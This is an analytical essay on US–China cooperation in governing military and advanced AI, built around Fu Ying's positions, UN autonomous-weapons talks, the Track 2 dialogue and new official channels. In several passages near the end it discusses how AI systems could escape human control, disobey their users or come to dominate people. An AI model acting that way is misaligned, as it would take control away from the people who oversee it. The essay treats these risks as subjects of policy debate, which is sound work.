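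Zhu and Su suspect another motive for the shift. A technologically strong state may prefer rules about conduct because they leave it free to secure its lead in equipment first. At the same summit, the Dutch general Onno Eichelsheim agreed that war is dirty but argued that his country would have to adopt military AI as long as its competitors were rapidly advancing. Generals in every other country can make the same argument. This is the gap in Fu's fourth step, which goes from danger to common rules.

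Strong states sometimes accept limits. Zhu and colleagues cite Greg Allen's comparison of AI with biological weapons, which the United States stopped developing for offensive use in 1969. American nuclear weapons already deterred such attacks, so the country gave up little. By analogy, governments should find it easiest to renounce AI weapons that add little to their security or that might escape their control. Zhu and colleagues also discuss a proposal to permit mainly defensive weapons, with limits on range, ammunition and autonomy, and to keep unpredictable systems that evolve or copy themselves out of war.

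States may agree to give up only weapons they never wanted. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China described lethal autonomous weapons by five features: they kill, they operate without human control throughout a mission, nobody can stop them once they start, they attack regardless of the target, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Critics reasonably call this description narrow, because few commanders would want a weapon with all five features. Kania (2020) found that China's armed forces and defence industry were investing significantly in robotics and swarms. A drone swarm that an officer could call back would fall outside the description, even if nobody approved its individual attacks.

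Like China, the United States has kept its options open. Zhu and Su report that in July 2022 it and its allies proposed "good practices" for autonomous weapons instead of a ban. They argued that fully autonomous lethal weapons did not yet exist and that better technology would reduce the remaining risks. Ten countries with little military AI, including Argentina, wanted to ban developing, trading, deploying or using these weapons. A narrow ban would still be a useful first step if governments agreed to widen it later. China would be a more convincing advocate of common rules if it accepted limits on weapons it intends to build.

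### Why no single approach has won

Zhu and colleagues identify three competing approaches to governing military AI and expect none to dominate soon. Arms-control specialists want the great powers to restrain themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union eventually did. One version combines a treaty, a non-binding code of conduct and agreements among the major powers on particular weapons. But nuclear arms control took decades to negotiate, and today's rivals trust each other little.

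The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seven non-governmental organisations founded in 2012, seeks a total ban. Some of its leaders had helped to win the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs. Landmines are easy to define, but governments do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Autonomous weapons are also more useful than mines, so armies will resist a ban more strongly. And campaigners against landmines could show photographs of people maimed by mines, but there was no clear evidence of a humanitarian disaster from autonomous weapons. Public opinion helps the campaign somewhat. In a 2021 Ipsos survey of 28 countries that Zhu and Su cite, about 61 per cent of respondents opposed these weapons and about 21 per cent supported them. Opposition was lower in the two leading AI powers, at 55 per cent in the United States and 42 per cent in China.

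The third approach relies on engineers. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company analysed drone video for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But engineers disagree among themselves, and patriotism and money will lead some to work for the military. So if one company refuses, a government can look for another supplier, as the American government could in its dispute with Anthropic.

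States can also deflect pressure without accepting limits. Zhu and colleagues note that states can argue that better technology will make autonomous weapons more lawful, place the weapons in the deep sea far from civilians, or publish ethical principles and promise restraint. The three approaches are therefore unlikely to succeed quickly, but they can still help, since campaigners can define what is unacceptable while diplomats negotiate and engineers refuse particular projects. Zhu and colleagues suggest that governments try to agree on realistic situations, such as the attack near a dam, instead of waiting for a definition that fits every weapon.

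### What the UN has produced

The most familiar complaint about the UN is that it is slow, and its talks on autonomous weapons largely support this. Governments took up the subject in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Ten years later, Bode, Qiao-Franco and Watts (2023) judged that the talks had stalled, although armed forces were reportedly already using loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Some of these might qualify as autonomous weapons. The delay is harmful because each unchallenged use makes the practice look more normal.

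Other forums can move faster. More than 60 countries endorsed a call to action at the Dutch summit in 2023, and *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) counts at least seven international initiatives on military AI. Governments can agree quickly when they promise little or when the most reluctant stay away. Governments negotiated the landmine treaty outside the usual UN process, and the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

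The UN's broader work on AI has advanced further. It has set up a scientific panel on AI and held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The panel could help with what Zhu and Su call a shortage of knowledge. A few rich or powerful countries produce most AI research, and smaller states have less data and expertise to judge the systems they buy. A shared scientific assessment would give their diplomats a source of information besides rivals and suppliers. But neither the panel nor the dialogue can order a state to do anything, and armies are unlikely to hand over their most sensitive data.

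Governments have asked an expert group in Geneva to draft elements of an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding one. The instrument's content matters as well as its legal status. If negotiators adopted a definition like China's from 2018, even a binding treaty would ban almost none of the weapons that armies plan to use. A non-binding text that covered ordinary drone swarms and required a named officer to answer for each mission could change more, provided that armies wrote it into their own orders.

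## From the article to US–China talks on AI

In November 2019, seven months after the article, Fu took her case for common rules to a panel with Kissinger and Schmidt. She argued that before China and the United States could discuss how to handle AI, they had to decide whether to do it together or "turn each other into enemies". Together, she said, they could make the technology "symbiotic with humans", but decoupling, or cutting their economic and technological ties, would tear the world apart. Superintelligence still seemed remote to her, so the danger she described came almost entirely from the two governments. Kissinger shared the worry, and Fu later recalled him warning that if the two countries diverged, they would compete across the entire world.

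Fu also thought some of the hostility rested on a misunderstanding. She said Americans feared Chinese domination of AI partly because they had misread Beijing's 2017 development plan, which aims to make China a leading innovation centre by 2030 but not the only one. She wanted China to publish proper translations of its major documents. These would help, but Americans could read the plan correctly and still worry, because its goals, as Fu lists them in the Chinese text of her remarks, include reaching a world-leading level in AI theory, technology and applications.

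### The dialogue with Brookings

By then the Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security was a month old. In *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a webinar by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, CISS's deputy director Xiao Qian recalled how it started. Brookings approached Fu about holding talks after Tsinghua held a session on AI governance at a forum in July 2019. The teams met in Beijing that October and in Munich the following February, then moved online because of the pandemic. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds by June 2026.

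Chris Meserole, who helped launch the talks for Brookings, hoped they would reduce the danger of an arms race. AI increases that danger when one side believes the other doesn't understand how these systems fail and will therefore rush them into service, because it then has a reason to cut corners too. So in the early rounds each team wrote down its understanding of how AI can fail and sent it to the other. A memo can't prove what an army will do, but it makes it harder to argue that the other side is ignorant of the risks.

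The participants kept their discussions confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen described the first three rounds. The teams had discussed which targets AI weapons should never attack, how to keep attacks proportionate, what data developers may use to train the weapons, and what role the two countries should play in writing international norms. They agreed that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that the talks should continue. Agreeing to this didn't require much compromise, because most of the disagreement is about what "appropriate" means.

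The Chinese team proposed a way to make it more precise. Experts would grade weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, and could then work out what the human role should be at each. This seems more useful than a single line between autonomous weapons and all others. But an operator may be able to switch the same drone from one level to another in flight, so the grades would have to apply to missions as well as machines.

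Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, designed scenarios for the talks. The early ones were short hypothetical cases, and even the first set included AI and nuclear use. Later, when the participants could meet in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and dealt with an AI accident during a conventional war. Schneider wrote the accidents so that either country could have caused them, which meant neither side had to defend its own government. Sometimes the Chinese team chose the scenarios, and the differences between the two sides' proposals were a clue to what each feared most.

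The teams also found that they were using the same words for different things. According to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), the Chinese experts proposed 64 terms for a glossary and the Americans 42, and the two teams reached a joint interpretation of 25. The first six included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams compared the definitions their governments had already published instead of trying to write one shared definition for each of these. They released a glossary in August 2024. Diplomats can use it to see where the two governments mean different things by "autonomous weapon", but they still have to negotiate those differences.

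Other differences remained. Schneider said in January 2025 that the United States had published its policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for similar documents from China. The teams also disagreed about artificial general intelligence. Lu Chuanying, a fellow at CISS, doubted that current methods would lead to it, though Xiao said Chinese experts were debating the question fiercely. Schneider thought the more important question was when leaders would believe a system was good enough to trust with strategic decisions. That is probably the better question for military talks, since a government can hand decisions to a system that isn't ready to make them.

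The agenda has since moved towards the behaviour of AI systems themselves. According to CISS (2026), more than 40 participants at the fourteenth round, held in Munich in February 2026, worked on terms related to "loss of control". They also discussed alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) and the use of AI by terrorists and other non-state actors.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

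In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In April of that year, Brookings had written that the American and Chinese teams of experts both understood that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision and be responsible for it. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said two months after Lima that the presidents had "endorsed this principle".

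The order of events suggests that the experts influenced the presidents, but Kahl did not explain how the idea reached either one. The United States had already adopted the principle for its own forces in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so the main change in Lima was that China publicly agreed to it. The dialogue may have helped with that. CISS lists two retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University among the Chinese participants, and it mentions others who preferred to stay anonymous. Such people could have told Chinese officials which wording the Americans would accept. But few leaders want to let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the two presidents might well have agreed without any help.

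The agreement also leaves a lot of room for AI. A president could make the decision personally, based on a warning from an AI system, and still respect the agreement. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS who contributed to the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He suggests examining each step of nuclear deployment and decision-making for risks, and asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle. He does not expect quick progress, because nuclear forces are secret and neither government could easily verify what the other had done.

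### Fu in Paris

In February 2025 Fu spoke at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, where someone asked why China had no AI safety institute, the kind of government body that Britain and the United States had set up to test advanced models. According to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she answered that China had a network with government support that was "equivalent" to such an institute, and had chosen a network so that everyone could take part. The network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, made its public debut at the summit.

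Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, give reasons to doubt the word "equivalent". They found few signs that the association would test models itself. Some of its members test models, including for whether they would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. Singer and colleagues also offer a less idealistic explanation for the network. Several groups had been competing to become China's safety institute, and a coalition saved the government from having to choose one. They think the government supports the network mainly to gain a place in international discussions, while economic growth remains the priority at home.

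Fu's position in the association is informal. Singer and colleagues note that its website does not mention her, although she wrote a newspaper article about its launch. Her claim of equivalence holds up for a foreign institute that wants a Chinese counterpart to talk to, but much less well for one that wants to know whether a particular Chinese model is safe.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, sat on the same panel. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu poked fun at the report in front of him. In her own account, she is more polite and says the report received much attention in China.

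Fu and Bengio differed on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Fu argued that openness helps people find and repair weaknesses quickly, and she was more concerned about large companies that keep their models completely opaque. Bengio replied that bad actors could misuse open models, but he accepted that openness makes problems easier to find. Fu is right about finding flaws, but repairing them is harder because developers can't recall the copies people already have. This is a serious argument against releasing the most capable models if the worry is loss of control. Fu was also defending an approach that, as she notes, most Chinese companies prefer.

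Her main complaint in Paris was about geopolitics. *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), a newspaper version of her remarks, describes two levels of concern in China, the risks of today's applications and those of future technology, and adds geopolitical interference as a third. Fu pictures technological progress as a rising curve and US–China relations as a falling one, and thinks it matters that they have crossed. The curves measure different things, so the crossing point means little, but there is a sensible idea behind the picture. American companies are ahead in building models and Chinese companies in applying them, so each country probably sees failures that the other would like to know about.

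### Rivalry and loss of control

In the same article Fu writes that if countries remain at odds and use advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". In the 2019 article she considered only known technology and assumed that states would control what they built, but here she suggests that they could lose that control through rivalry. She does not explain how, but one possible way follows from Meserole's point about cutting corners. Governments that fear each other may deploy systems before testing them properly, then give the systems more and more decisions because human officers are too slow.

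It is hard to say when Fu came to this view. She presents the sentence as something she told Kissinger in 2019, but it does not appear in the remarks from the November panel, which she published from her notes. In those remarks, she describes technology as something the two countries might use to hurt each other. She may have made the comment in the discussion that followed, or on another occasion, since in 2025 she described Kissinger and Schmidt attending a different forum. Later worries may also have affected how she remembers her earlier position. Either way, she gave the idea far more prominence in 2025.

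Fu's longest treatment of the subject is *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, published in *Horizons* (Issue No. 32, Autumn 2025), the journal of the international relations think tank CIRSD. Parts of the essay were probably written earlier, because its account of American policy mostly stops in May 2023, although it mentions a Chinese safety framework from September 2025. Fu says that Washington has shown little willingness to discuss AI governance with China, but she leaves out the official meeting the two governments held in 2024.

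Much of the essay is a review of *The Age of AI* (2021), by Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Fu follows them in arguing that earlier inventions extended something familiar, as the car was a faster carriage, whereas AI takes over some of the thinking and can reach a correct answer without showing how. She thinks it is dangerous to entrust AI with decisions about war, because people who have seen the suffering war causes may turn against it and AI cannot. She also cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI may eventually influence or even control human beings.

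Fu is mostly reporting other people's fears here, though with sympathy. China, she writes, has a system of rules that "regulates AI's ultimate uses" and aims to prevent abuse in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology. Such rules work when a user is in charge but offer little protection against a system that has stopped obeying its users, so her practical proposals remain close to the assumption she made in 2019.

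Her confidence in cooperation is also too high. According to CISS, she said in Paris that people would be able to control AI if the United States and China cooperated with each other and with everyone else. Good relations would make it easier to share warnings or to slow down together. But a laboratory could still lose control of a system through an ordinary technical mistake, and researchers as yet have no reliable methods of prevention for the governments to share.

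The concern has meanwhile reached the top of the Chinese government. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* notes that Xi referred explicitly to "loss of control" in his speech at the conference in July 2026. Chinese officials had long spoken of "controllability", but that word can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology.

### The American objection

When Fu appeals for cooperation, she usually also complains about American restrictions. In 2019 she warned against decoupling, and in 2025 she accused the United States of trying to block China's technological progress and of "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". An American sceptic can answer that Beijing wants these restrictions lifted anyway, because China would gain even if AI became no safer, and that safety is a convenient argument for lifting them.

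Some Americans who favour talks want to limit them to shared technical problems. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would include cyberattacks and unreliable systems but exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models. Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that in such talks even unofficial experts might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal how capable their own country's systems are.

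Fu's answer has hardly changed since 2019. She argues that neither country can monopolise technological progress, and that if the United States cuts China off, China will find other partners or develop its own technology, and American companies will lose influence. She was at least partly right that China would develop its own. Singer and colleagues treat DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, as confirmation that China's advanced AI had become globally competitive. Restrictions may still have slowed China down, which an American who wants to stay a year ahead would count as success.

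This argument is about whether restrictions work, not whether safety talks depend on lifting them. The Cold War suggests that such talks can go ahead without that. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recalls that the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised nuclear launches. It did so while restricting Soviet access to many other Western technologies. David Edelman, an American participant in the Track 2 talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks rest on "mutual interest", not mutual trust. If both countries gain from a particular safety measure, it matters less that one of them also wants something else. But Fu has a point about the atmosphere, since Xiao said that new sanctions made the dialogue more difficult.

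### The return of official talks

In 2020 Fu called for the two governments to start official discussions. They held one meeting under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls it "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and outcome. Xi and Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to try again. In September, seven years after the experts began talking, the two governments established a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government calls it the AI dialogue.

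The official Chinese position now sounds much like Fu's. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States had both the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts...* (2026). He also wanted them to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards".

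The incident channel may be more useful than the general statements. In the June 2026 report, Xiao warns that governments may increasingly mistake a system failure for a hostile act. If an American AI agent malfunctioned and shut down part of a Chinese power grid, Washington could use a working channel to explain within minutes that nobody had ordered an attack. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it, and the best evidence would be technical records that the American government might not want to share.
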